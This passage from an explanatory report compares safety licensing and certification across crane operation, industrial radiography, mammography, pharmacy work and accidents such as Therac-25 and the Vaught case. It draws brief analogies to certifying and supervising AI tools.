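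The National Safety Council tried to separate the effect of the 2010 rule from this kind of trend. Crane deaths in American construction averaged about 36 a year from 1997 to 2010 and 17.4 a year afterwards. After allowing for the existing decline, the researchers found no statistically significant change in 2010 or 2018. The certifier's foundation had little reason to want this result, which makes it more believable.

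It is weak evidence that certificates do nothing, however. In 2010 OSHA also tightened the rules on ground conditions, assembly and power lines, while the deadline for certificates was still years away. The 2018 date is a better test of compulsory certification, but gaps in the federal data left only four usable years after it, and many operators already had certificates by then. The case for certifying crane operators is therefore plausible but much less secure than the case for licensing midwives, where researchers could compare states that changed their laws at different times.

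The same study included a survey in which 91% of respondents agreed that working with certified people made sites safer. The researchers sent it to NCCCO's mailing list of about 42,500 certified people, so the figure is not very informative. More interestingly, 73% of operators said certification had made them more confident with load charts, but only 61% said the same about handling loads. Although confidence is not the same as competence, the gap is what one would expect if certification mainly improves book knowledge.

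### Safer machines

Regulators and manufacturers also try to make the crane itself safer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes voluntary standards for building, inspecting and operating cranes. California requires a certificate for any crane that can lift more than three tons, as Legalfina's *Section § 7375* explains. Tower cranes need a new certificate every year and whenever they move to another site. With a few exceptions, inspectors may not certify a crane in which they or their employer have a financial interest. This restriction is stricter than the federal rule on operators, which leaves the final evaluation to the operator's employer.

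Other protection is built into the crane. *Crane-Related Deaths*, a pilot study of OSHA's accident reports, describes sensors that detect an overload, switches that stop a part from moving too far, and devices that keep the hook assembly from being pulled into the tip of the boom. These can reduce or eliminate some kinds of failure, but according to the study, engineering is unlikely ever to make crane work simple.

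Safety devices also give the operator more to learn. OSHA points out that he may have to land a load safely after an electronic aid fails mid-lift, and that some cranes can still run with the protective computer switched off. One training company told OSHA that the materials in some newer cranes leave less room for error. An operator who learned on older equipment may not realise this.

### Deaths that an operator's test cannot prevent

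Most of the people who die in crane accidents are not operators. In HAAG's collection of 507 accidents, 141 employees died, and only 28 of them were operating the crane. The National Safety Council puts operators at 29% of crane deaths from 2015 to 2024. A careless operator can kill somebody else by dropping a load, but a load may also fall because a rigger, the worker who attaches it, made a mistake that the operator could not see from the cab. A former operator told the National Safety Council's researchers that one shackle placed sideways can reduce the rigging's capacity by 60%. Federal law does not require riggers to have certificates.

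Ground conditions are partly within the operator's control. The written exam covers them, and a good operator will refuse to set up on soft soil. But he may not know that somebody dug up and refilled the ground last year, and OSHA makes the company in charge of the site responsible for preparing it. The problem comes up often because mobile cranes are set up in a new place for each job. *Crane-Related Fatalities in the Construction Industry*, a study of OSHA's investigations from 1997 to 2003, found that mobile cranes accounted for over 84% of the deaths.

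A crane can also collapse while a crew is assembling it or taking it apart, when no operator is using it to lift loads. Site managers decide whether to ask for a power line to be switched off and whether people may walk beneath a load. The National Safety Council notes that investigators regularly find failures of planning, supervision and communication behind crane accidents.

It is hard to say what share of deaths these causes explain. California's figures classify accidents by what physically happened, and a death from a power line could be the fault of the operator, the site manager or both. Older federal data also have gaps. McCann, Gittleman and Watters report in *Crane-Related Deaths in Construction & Recommendations for Their Prevention* that the official code for crane deaths missed many workers struck by loads.

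### When a new evaluation is needed

Combining a general certificate with a test on the actual machine and task would be unworkable if every small change required a new test. Texas contractors warned OSHA that a crane's configuration can change from job to job and that nobody could evaluate an operator on every version. OSHA therefore requires a new evaluation only when the work calls for substantially different skills, and the employer must be able to justify a decision to skip one. An operator who has shown he can lift bundles of steel may also lift plywood, but needs a further evaluation before swinging a wrecking ball. If a familiar crane gets a new computer system, the employer must make sure the operator can use it, but can limit the evaluation to what has changed.

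The same approach could work for the hospital tool that checks head scans for bleeding. A clinician would need a general qualification in using such tools, and the hospital would test her on this one with scans like those of its own patients. The hospital would record the software version and settings, much as a crane record names the model and configuration. Deciding when to repeat the test would be harder than for cranes. A crane operator can usually see that the controls have moved, whereas an update to the tool could change which bleeds it misses without changing how the screen looks.

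## Radiography, where person, machine and site are all licensed

American crane rules deal with the operator, the crane and the building site separately. By contrast, a company needs a licence to do industrial radiography, which uses gamma rays to find cracks in welds and castings. The company is then responsible for its staff, its equipment and the places where they use it.

The radiographer works with a small capsule of radioactive metal, kept in a shielded device called a camera. She puts film behind the weld, stands well back and turns a crank that pushes the capsule out through a tube. After the exposure she cranks it back. Occasionally the capsule sticks or comes loose. She can't see or feel radiation, so she may walk up to the unshielded capsule without knowing.

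### Licensing the company and certifying the radiographer

The American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Licenses for Industrial Radiography and Radiation Safety Requirements for Industrial Radiographic Operations* (1997), usually called Part 34. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces them, but 40 states have agreements to regulate radioactive materials in its place, under compatible rules (NRC, 2026).

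To get a licence, a company must submit its training programme, its operating and emergency procedures, and its plan for inspecting its own staff. It must list its permanent sites and explain who is responsible for what. It must also name a radiation safety officer who has the authority to stop work and normally has at least 2,000 hours of experience as a radiographer.

A new radiographer needs at least two months of on-the-job training, plus instruction in radiation safety, instruments, equipment, regulations and past accidents. She also needs a certificate from a state or an independent body, valid for three to five years. Companies may not let anyone act as a radiographer without this certificate, so it is in effect an operator licence. The certificate exam is multiple choice, and nobody supervising an independent body's exam may work for the same company as any candidate. The radiographer's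 company must then test her on its own procedures and give her a practical exam on its own devices. Radiographers have needed both the certificate and the company's tests since 1999. OSHA did not require a similar combination for crane operators until 2018.

After she qualifies, a radiographer is also checked much more often than a crane operator. The safety officer or a deputy must watch her do a real job at least every six months. If she has done no radiography for six months since her last inspection, she must pass another practical exam before going back to work. A company whose only radiographer is also its safety officer needs no inspection programme. She would otherwise be inspecting herself, but the exemption leaves the smallest firms with the least internal checking.

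### The camera, the site and the second person

Part 34 also requires features that make a camera safer whoever uses it. The camera must automatically lock the capsule in place when it returns to the shielded position, and the coupling between capsule and cable must not disconnect by accident. The tube must withstand crushing and kinking. Staff must check the equipment before each day's use and test the capsule for leaks every six months.

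When companies do radiography at their own sites, they must normally use a shielded room with alarms or a control that cuts the radiation when someone enters. Field sites have no shielded room, so the rules there rely more on people. Everyone wears an alarm that sounds at a set level of radiation. After each exposure, someone must approach the camera with a separate meter and confirm that the capsule is back inside before touching the equipment. This is a good rule because the meter works even if the crank, cable or lock fails.

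Field work also requires two qualified people. A union of operating engineers petitioned for this requirement, and 35 of 38 comments on the petition supported it, according to the Federal Register (1997). The second person can be an assistant, who must have passed the company's written and practical tests but does not need an outside certificate. The second person is there to keep strangers out of the danger area and help in an emergency.

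The NRC originally expected both people to watch the operation directly. In 2021 it decided that the second person could do other tasks nearby, as long as they knew what was going on and could step in. In May 2026 it proposed writing this interpretation into the rule. A second person working nearby may still be able to stop a passer-by from walking in, but they are probably less likely to notice that the radiographer has forgotten to use the meter, though the rule never explicitly gave them that job.

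The same proposal would change the rules for cameras. Part 34 still refers to an equipment standard from 1980, although a newer one replaced it in 1991. The NRC wants to drop the fixed reference and require companies to use devices that regulators have evaluated and registered. A regulator that writes a specific technical standard into law has to amend the law whenever the standard changes, and the NRC had not done so for 35 years.

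### When a crew skips the checks

Despite these rules, people can still walk up to a camera without checking it. *Firm Faces NRC Safety Fines for Radiography Violations* (gHale, 2026) describes an event on 14 August 2025 at an Alaskan site of Acuren Inspection, which holds an NRC licence. After an exposure, a radiographer and an assistant approached the camera without using a meter or checking the crank to make sure the capsule had returned. The radiographer also failed to supervise the assistant. The company had no instructions for what to do if a personal alarm went off unexpectedly, although Part 34 specifically requires them.

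The first three failures are operator errors, but the missing instructions were the company's fault. The NRC proposed fining the company $36,000. If the NRC could have disciplined only the radiographer, the next crew would still have had no instructions for the alarm. The NRC had also proposed fining Acuren $16,000 over a job near Bay City, Michigan, where a radiographer worked without a second qualified person and unauthorised people entered the restricted area.

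The NRC can hold individual workers responsible as well as companies. Its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* includes a September 2024 notice to a radiographer who broke the two-person rule. Enforcement cases don't show how often crews fail to use the meter, because inspectors see only a small fraction of jobs and crews are likely to follow the rules more carefully when an inspector is there.

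### Mammography and the quality of the image

Part 34 limits people's exposure to radiation but doesn't regulate image quality. In mammography, the X-ray examination of breasts for cancer, a blurred image can be as dangerous as a faulty machine. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 therefore covers image quality as well as staff, equipment and the facility. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Act, and since October 1994 facilities have needed a certificate under it to offer mammography legally.

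The Act and the FDA's rules set separate requirements for the technologist who takes the picture, the physician who reads it and the physicist who tests the machine. Technologists need a state licence or a recognised certificate, then 40 hours of mammography training and 25 supervised examinations. Physicians must keep reading at least 960 examinations every two years. Each year, the physicist surveys the equipment and an inspector visits the facility.

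An accrediting body reviews patients' images from each facility. Staff also X-ray a "phantom", a block of plastic containing fibres, specks and lumps that imitate signs of cancer, and count how many they can see. The facility fails if the picture is bad, whether the cause is a worn-out machine, a careless technologist or poor processing. The test can therefore catch faults that the regulator did not anticipate.

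| | Industrial radiography | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Independent certificate, employer's tests, observation every six months | Separate requirements for technologist, physician and physicist |
| Machine | Design standard, daily checks, leak tests | Equipment standard, yearly survey by a physicist |
| Site or company | Company licence, approved procedures, two people for field work | Accreditation, federal certificate, yearly inspection |
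| Quality of the image | No requirement | Phantom test and review of patients' images |

Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to assess what the Act had achieved. Before the Act took effect, 11% of the facilities tested failed an image quality test, according to GAO's *Mammography Services* (1997). By 1997 the national figure was 2%. Compliance also improved quickly. *FDA's Mammography Inspections*, another GAO report, covers about 1,500 facilities that inspectors had visited twice by mid-1996. Significant violations fell from 26% of these facilities on the first visit to about 10% on the second.

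This is encouraging, but the law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no group of unregulated facilities to compare with. A voluntary accreditation scheme had existed since 1987, and images might have kept improving without the Act. The GAO also found that inspectors did not all work the same way, which makes the violation figures less reliable. Even so, the fall from 11% to 2% is better evidence than the survey of certified crane workers, because it comes from testing images rather than asking people whether they felt safer.

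It is less clear whether the Act led doctors to find more cancers early. Better images should help, but GAO's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (1998) concluded that neither the data nor the methods existed to establish the link. One weakness is that the rules set a minimum for how many examinations a physician reads but not for how many cancers she finds, so she can meet every requirement and still read mammograms poorly.

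Licensing theory predicts that higher standards will drive some providers out. The GAO found in 1998 that the Act had not affected access to mammography. By 2006 more facilities were closing than opening, according to the GAO's *Mammography*, but national capacity was still adequate. The closures often had financial causes, and it is hard to say how much of the financial pressure came from regulation.

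### State licences for other radiographers

No equivalent federal system covers the people who take ordinary medical X-rays and CT scans. In 1981 Congress passed a law that set model standards for their training and certification but left the states free to ignore them. Most states now require a licence. Some license only certain kinds of work or let people who have taken a short course do simple X-rays, and a few have long required no licence. Many hospitals in those states still require a private certificate, so the qualifications operators need in practice vary less between states than the laws do.

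This variation between states should make it possible to measure how licensing affects patients, but researchers have mostly measured its effect on pay. Timmons and Thornton's *The Effects of Licensing on the Wages of Radiologic Technologists* (2008) found that licensing raised wages by up to about 7%. Repeated X-rays and unnecessary doses would be more useful measures of quality, but states do not record them consistently enough to compare well.

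### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) to treat cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened, largely from public documents, because no authority ever officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

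The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than usual at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into place for X-rays and out of the way for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it went straight into the patient.

This happened twice at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The first accident went as follows.

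1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. The machine began setting its magnets for the strong beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up the screen, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom within those eight seconds.
3. The part of the program that set the beam did not register the change, because it was not checking for edits properly while the magnets moved. Another part did register it and put the turntable in the position for electrons.
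4. The screen showed the correct treatment, so she turned on the beam.
5. In less than a second, the patient received an estimated 165 to 250 grays (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation) in one small area. His doctor had prescribed 1.8.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the code, and a note from the manufacturer described it only as a "dose input 2" error, which could mean a dose that was too high or too low. The screen also showed that the patient had received far less than the prescribed dose, because the machine's sensors could not measure a beam that strong. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get up. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

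Operators routinely pressed "P" because the machine often stopped over minor problems. After many kinds of fault, they could continue by pressing that one key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The Tyler operator also believed that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, another operator kept pressing the key until the machine locked, because the screen showed that the patient had received no dose.

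The first shot in Tyler resulted from a system fault under correct use, since a careful operator should correct a typing mistake before treatment. The second resulted from a system fault that the operator failed to catch, but she deserves little of the blame because the only reading she had suggested an underdose. More practice would not have helped. The fault appeared only when the operator edited quickly, so an experienced operator was more likely to trigger it than a beginner.

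Skilled people proved essential after the second accident in Tyler. The hospital's physicist and the same operator practised entering the treatment until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce it and had told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. Staff in Yakima, Washington, also struggled to recognise the damage when a patient developed red stripes on her hip in December 1985. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after the later accidents, when the cause became clear.

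Regulation of the machine had also failed. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam. AECL removed much of this hardware from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. American regulators allowed the new machine onto the market as equivalent to existing ones, and AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. AECL guessed that a faulty switch had caused the Hamilton accident, and claimed that its fix made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima machine received this fix three months before its patient was injured.

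A second overdose in Yakima in January 1987 came from a different bug, so repairing the Tyler fault alone would not have been enough. AECL then added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, which Leveson and Turner describe as an independent protection against many kinds of hardware and software failure. The company also added a separate sensor for the turntable's position, improved the error messages and no longer let operators press one key to continue after a dose fault.

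Careful testing of the code would have been worthwhile, but it would not prevent most accidents of this kind. Leveson and Turner note that computer-related accidents usually come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation the designers forgot to consider. A certifier who checks only that software meets its specification will miss these mistakes.

### The brain-scan overexposures of 2009

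In October 2009 the FDA announced that a hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the expected dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital was Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The patients were having perfusion scans, which show how blood flows through the brain after a suspected stroke. They should have received at most 0.5 grays to the head but received 3 to 4. Some had reddened skin, and many lost patches of hair.

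The overdoses went unnoticed for 18 months. In February 2008 the hospital had begun using a new set of saved instructions for these scans, and its staff misunderstood how one of the scanner's built-in settings affected the dose. The technologists who later scanned patients simply selected the saved instructions. The hospital discovered the problem in August 2009, after a patient reported losing hair.

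The doctors would not have noticed the overdoses from the images, because more radiation usually makes a CT image clearer. Hair loss appears weeks after a scan, when most patients have gone home, and a stroke patient may not connect it with the scanner. The scanner displayed the dose, but the staff had to look at the number and know what it should be. They evidently did not do this for any of the 206 patients.

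The FDA later identified about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It found that the scanners would not have given these doses if staff had followed the manufacturers' specifications. The overexposures were therefore mainly operator errors on scanners that worked properly. They also resemble cases where a system is changed after approval, except that the hospital made the change rather than the manufacturer. Cases occurred both in California, which licensed radiographers at the time, and in Alabama, which did not. Licensing therefore did not prevent all overexposures, but six hospitals are too few to tell whether it made them less likely.

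Saved settings remove some of the protection that comes from human operators making different mistakes. One wrong choice at Cedars-Sinai affected every patient who had that scan, even though each technologist who relied on it was probably competent. A hospital could make the same mistake when configuring an AI tool that reads images.

Most of the changes afterwards concerned the machines and the hospitals. In 2010 an industry standard introduced an alert that appears before a scan if the planned dose is above a set level, and the FDA suggested a level of 1 gray for the strongest warning. All the Cedars-Sinai overdoses would have triggered that warning, but a correct scan at 0.5 grays would not. This matters because staff would soon start clicking past an alert that appeared on ordinary scans, as they did with the Therac-25's messages. In 2016 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older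 Americans, began paying less for outpatient scans on machines without such features.

California passed its own law in 2010. Hospitals there must record the dose of each CT scan, have a physicist verify the scanner's dose readings every year, and report serious overdoses to the state and the patient. Facilities also need accreditation. A yearly check could have caught the Cedars-Sinai error sooner, but only if the physicist had tested the brain scan with the settings the hospital was using.

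## Pharmacy work, with graded licences and automated dispensing

More people handle a medicine than an X-ray, and American law requires separate permission for almost every step between the factory and the patient. Pharmacy is also unusual in letting people with little training do much of the work, as long as someone with a fuller licence is responsible for it.

### From the approved drug to the patient

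The FDA approves a drug and its label after reviewing evidence that the drug is safe and effective for particular uses. A licensed prescriber, still almost always a person, decides whether a particular patient should have the drug. A licensed pharmacist then checks for a wrong dose or a dangerous combination and makes sure the right drug is in the container. Technicians do much of the counting, measuring and mixing, and in hospitals a licensed nurse usually gives the drug to the patient.

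The pharmacy needs its own licence and must name a pharmacist in charge. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *New Requirements for Nonresident Pharmacies* gave out-of-state pharmacies until July 2026 to show that this pharmacist has full authority to ensure compliance with the state's rules, including those on labelling, records and staffing.

When a pharmacy compounds a drug, mixing or preparing it for an individual patient, the FDA has usually approved the ingredients but not the mixture, so the patient depends on the people who made and checked it.

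New York divides pharmacy workers into three tiers. Pharmacists are at the top. Below them, registered technicians may help with compounding. They must be at least 18, have finished high school and hold a certificate from an accredited national programme, according to the University at Buffalo's *Technician Parity for Compounding* (2026). Their registration is in effect an operator licence. Until 2025 they could help with compounding only in hospitals. Unlicensed assistants, the lowest tier, may do only tasks that need no licence.

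Many states were late to register or license pharmacy technicians. Pharmacy Times lists five, including New York, that still did neither in December 2015.

State rules differ in detail, but a comparison by the California State Board of Pharmacy (2022) shows a common pattern. Technicians may count, pour and package drugs, but a pharmacist must verify the result before it reaches the patient. Technicians may not advise patients or make professional judgments.

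### How many technicians one pharmacist may supervise

Many states also set a supervision ratio, which limits how many workers one licensed person may supervise. The New York State Education Department sets separate limits for registered technicians and unlicensed assistants. Arkansas relaxed its rules in October 2025, according to the chain pharmacy trade association NACDS (2025). The legislation tracker LegiPlex describes a Minnesota bill that would loosen the limit there, and the Mercatus Center lists states with no limit.

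| State | Limit for each pharmacist |
|---|---|
| New York | Two registered technicians or four unlicensed assistants, and no more than four people in total |
| Minnesota | Three technicians, or four under the bill if at least one is certified |
| Arkansas | Four support staff, not counting clerks, delivery staff and some interns |
| Alaska, Illinois, Maryland, New Hampshire | None |

Limiting the number of technicians a pharmacist supervises gives her more time for each check, and the same reasoning would apply to one person supervising many AI agents. Suppose each technician fills 20 prescriptions an hour. If the pharmacist does nothing but check them, she has 90 seconds for each prescription with two technicians and 30 seconds with six. If technicians get one prescription in 200 wrong and she catches 94% of their mistakes, 3 in 10,000 prescriptions reach patients with a mistake. If hurrying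 reduces her catch rate to 80%, 10 in 10,000 do.

A ratio is still a crude rule, because four experienced technicians may need less supervision than one beginner. Minnesota's bill partly addresses this by linking the extra technician to a credential. The Mercatus Center objects that limits may make patients less safe by reducing the help available to an overworked pharmacist, and it reports that the harms people feared from looser ratios have not appeared. That is weak evidence, because hospitals don't have to report most drug mix-ups and a modest increase in errors could easily go unnoticed. But supporters of ratios don't have good evidence either. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2552* (2026), which would have introduced ratios, died in committee in February.

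### Technicians who check other technicians

In some hospitals, trained technicians do the final check on trays of individually packaged doses that other technicians have filled, a practice known as "tech-check-tech". *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists* compared the two groups at two hospitals. The technicians were accurate on 99.89% of doses and the pharmacists on 99.52%, so the pharmacists' error rate was more than four times as high. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

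Unlike ordinary technicians, these had gone through a closely supervised programme, and a certified checker had to be at least 99.8% accurate in audits of real work. Few licensing exams test the job so directly. The pharmacists had never had to meet the 99.8% standard, and their average accuracy was below it.

Accuracy figures also depend on how many mistakes there are to find. If the people filling the trays got 99.5% of doses right, a checker who approved every tray without looking would be accurate 99.5% of the time. The catch rate, the share of errors the checker notices, is more informative, but few studies have measured it. In two that did, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists caught 94%.

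The results are similar for some harder work. In *Chemotherapy order second check and error discovery rates by pharmacists and technicians*, pharmacists and specially trained technicians independently repeated the safety check on cancer drug orders before anyone mixed the drugs. They agreed 96.8% of the time, and the technicians correctly identified more errors. When other pharmacies handed the final product check to technicians, the rate of errors that threatened patients' safety went from roughly 0.05% to 0.07%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pharmacists' time with patients rose from 20% of their working day to 35%.

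Technicians can match pharmacists at comparing a tablet with a list, probably because a pharmacist's degree teaches little that helps with this. The degree matters more when the list is wrong. These studies therefore support giving narrow tasks to people with narrow qualifications, but they don't show that technicians could replace pharmacists more generally.

They also provide little evidence on whether a general technician certificate reduces errors, since the hospitals added their own training and audits. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards*, a systematic review, found 13 studies that reported on medication errors. Most found that technicians' work on the wards reduced errors, and the rest found no clear change. But adding a technician to a ward is different from requiring an existing technician to pass an exam.

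### The Emily Jerry case

Emily Jerry was two years old and about to receive her last dose of chemotherapy at a children's hospital in Cleveland, Ohio. On Sunday 26 February 2006, the pharmacist Eric Cropp arrived at work to find the computer system offline, a backlog of orders and too few staff, according to the trade magazine Drug Topics. Someone had also entered Emily's order as urgent by mistake.

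The technician needed a bag of ordinary saline, which is 0.9% salt. According to the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, she did not use a standard bag but filled one with a 23.4% solution, which was 26 times too strong. She later told investigators that she did not know an overdose of salt could kill. Cropp approved the bag, and Emily died three days after receiving it.

The technician testified that she had told Cropp something was wrong with the mixture, MedCity News reported. She testified against him in return for immunity, so her account deserves some caution. If it is true, the check failed even after a warning. Without a warning, the error would have been hard for Cropp to spot, because strong and weak salt solutions look the same in a bag.

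Cropp pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter. The court sentenced him to six months in jail, six months of house arrest, three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, according to the Emily Jerry Foundation. He had already lost his licence in 2007 because of the fatal error and 15 later, unrelated ones. Those 15 errors are hard to judge without knowing how serious they were and how much work he had checked. A checker as accurate as the pharmacists in the two-hospital study would make about 15 errors in 3,000 doses.

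The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors from health workers, regarded the death as a system error. The pharmacy's procedures for preparing such bags were incomplete and loosely enforced. The concentrated saline was within easy reach, although ISMP had long urged hospitals to lock it away or store it separately.

Ohio did not register technicians at the time. In 2009 the state passed "Emily's Law", which requires technicians to be at least 18, register with the pharmacy board and pass a board-approved exam. Pharmacy Times' *Tragic Pharmacy Technician Error Sparks Pursuit of Strengthened Regulations* credits the law to a campaign by Emily's father and his allies. Cropp also supported the law. In RxToolKit's *In My Own Words*, he wrote that his technician had only a high-school equivalency certificate and knew nothing about the different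 strengths of saline.

The law's aim was reasonable, because the danger of concentrated saline is as easy to teach as handwashing was to midwives, and a technician who understood it might have stopped. But an exam would not have fixed the short staffing that Sunday or the computer outage. Locking up the saline would have protected Emily whether or not the technician had passed an exam.

When a pharmacist must answer for a technician's work, the patient's family and the licensing board know who was responsible, and the pharmacist has a strong reason to check carefully. This works less well when the pharmacist cannot see the mistake or has no time to look for it. Cropp's licence made him responsible for the contents of the bag, but the hospital controlled how the saline was stored and how many people were on duty. Legal responsibility may also make a check look stronger than it is, because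 managers can point to a pharmacist's signature on every bag without asking how much the pharmacist could tell by looking at it.

### The RaDonda Vaught case

Automated dispensing cabinets reduce this dependence on one person's attention. Nearly every American hospital now keeps drugs on its wards in these computerised cupboards. Normally, a pharmacist reviews the order first, then the nurse selects the patient's name and sees only the drugs that patient is due to receive. In an emergency, the nurse can override the cabinet and take out a drug before the review.

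On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was waiting for a scan and felt claustrophobic. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a registered nurse, went to fetch it while training a new colleague. *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the main account of what followed, sets out the findings of inspectors for CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, beside the hospital's response.

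1. A pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 pm, which made the sedative available under Murphey's name. Vaught looked for "Versed", but the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam.
2. She could not find it, so she used the override and typed "VE". This gave her access to a much larger set of drugs, including vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles a patient needs to breathe.
3. A red box warned that overrides were for urgent orders. She chose the first drug on the list and took it out at 2:59.
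4. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back but did not recheck the name. Vecuronium comes as a powder, while Versed needs no mixing.
5. She gave the injection in the radiology department, which had no barcode scanner to compare the drug with the order. She then left. Another nurse had told the radiology staff that Murphey would not need monitoring, and their camera was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing.
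6. Staff called for emergency help at 3:29. Murphey died early the next morning.

Vaught was fully licensed, and her licence covered giving sedatives. She reported her mistake as soon as a colleague noticed the label. The FDA had approved both drugs, and the cabinet worked as designed.

### How an override becomes routine

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless. Vaught told the nursing board that she and her colleagues used overrides every day, even for a bag of fluids, because an upgrade to the hospital's records system was delaying the cabinets. A former colleague, called by the prosecution, confirmed the delays and said nurses could use overrides to get around them. Vanderbilt has not said how common this was, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*.

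Murphey's own records support Vaught on this point. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) points out that various nurses had given her almost two dozen drugs by override in the days before she died. The safety organisation ECRI noted that the federal report did not cover how many overrides nurses made each day. Without that number, it is hard to judge whether what Vaught did was unusual on the ward.

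The habit can develop without anyone deciding to ignore safety. Hospitals need an override because a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait for a pharmacist. When the normal route becomes slow, nurses start using the override for ordinary drugs. Nearly every time, the patient is treated sooner and without harm. If one override in 10,000 releases a dangerously wrong drug and the same red box appears every time, 9,999 of those warnings are false alarms. Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" in much the same way.

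A nursing licence offers little protection against this, because all the nurses using the shortcut are licensed and new nurses learn it from them. Hospital managers are better placed to notice it. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, reports advice that managers should track how often staff use overrides and reserve overrides for cases where even a short delay would endanger the patient. But there is no national standard for an acceptable rate, according to *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, by Said, Joosub and colleagues. Managers who see that 15% of withdrawals are overrides may not know whether that is too many.

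The routine use of overrides explains why Vaught used one, but not why she failed to read the name on the vial. The prosecution had a fair point, since reading the label is basic nursing and would have saved Murphey's life. ISMP answered that other nurses had missed the same warnings, and some had made the same mistake after typing the same two letters. In 2016 it had urged hospitals to store paralysing drugs more safely. The hazard was already known by then, because the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory had described nurses picking the wrong drug from a cabinet's alphabetical list years before Murphey's death. Both sides can be right, because a nurse can be careless in a way that a hospital should have expected and prepared for.

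### Who was punished

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught within days. The state health department, which oversees nursing licences, closed her case without action. It reopened the case in 2019, after her arrest, and she lost her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. *Nurse convicted in patient’s death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* (Farmer, 2026) describes how Vaught now tells others about the case.

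The hospital fared much better. The law required it to report the error to regulators, and it had not done so. The death certificate attributed the death to natural causes. An anonymous tip eventually led to the federal inspection. A state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the department did not fine or discipline the hospital. CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare contract, but its *Retraction of Termination Notice* (2018) withdrew the threat that December.

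The Medicare threat had one advantage over the action against Vaught's licence, because the hospital, unlike Vaught, could change its cabinets. ISMP also feared that her conviction would discourage other nurses from admitting mistakes. This is plausible, since prosecutors used her own admissions against her, though ISMP also had an interest of its own because it depends on voluntary reports.

### What hospitals and manufacturers changed

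Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018. It left rocuronium, a similar drug, on the list because it judged that delays in an emergency would be more dangerous than mix-ups. Most of the other changes came after the inspectors arrived that autumn. The hospital wrote rules for monitoring patients after risky drugs and required staff to complete training before starting a shift. It also changed the search, so that a nurse who wants a paralysing drug by override must type "PARA" and choose from a list of only paralysing drugs. This makes the accident much less likely and barely slows down someone who needs the drug.

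The FDA asked manufacturers in 2018 to print a red warning on the main label of such drugs as well as on the cap. Cabinet makers focused on the search box, where typing a third letter would have separated "VER" from "VEC". ISMP recommended requiring at least five letters. Omnicell added a five-letter option in 2020 but left it off by default. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reports that BD, the other large maker, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to move to five in 2022. By then, at least seven more hospital workers had taken out, or nearly given, the wrong drug after typing three letters or fewer. One of them had confused the same two drugs as Vaught, weeks after her arrest.

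Typing the first five letters of a drug's name does not always narrow the search to one drug. ISMP's *Call to Action* summarises a 2024 analysis by Flynn, Mieure and Myers, who counted how many opening letters drug names shared in real hospital lists. Among high-risk drugs, the longest overlap in a list was most often six letters. ISMP therefore wants cabinets to require more letters until only one drug matches.

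Longer searches also cause delays when nurses misspell drug names. One hospital group found nurses typing "morfine". A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She took it instead from an old cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. A stricter safeguard can thus lead staff to bypass it. She thought hospitals should isolate the most dangerous drugs and leave the search for other drugs unchanged.

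ISMP also recommends that cabinets display a question specific to the drug, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator. Murphey was awake and breathing on her own, so an honest answer would have exposed the mistake. Like the dose alerts on CT scanners, these questions would work only if they appeared rarely.

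## How AI systems are certified and what a certificate leaves out

Certifying an AI system works roughly like certifying a drug or an X-ray machine. The developer gathers evidence, and someone checks it against a list of requirements. The European Union has the most detailed procedure, called a conformity assessment, but for many systems an employee of the developer will do the checking.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in Europe

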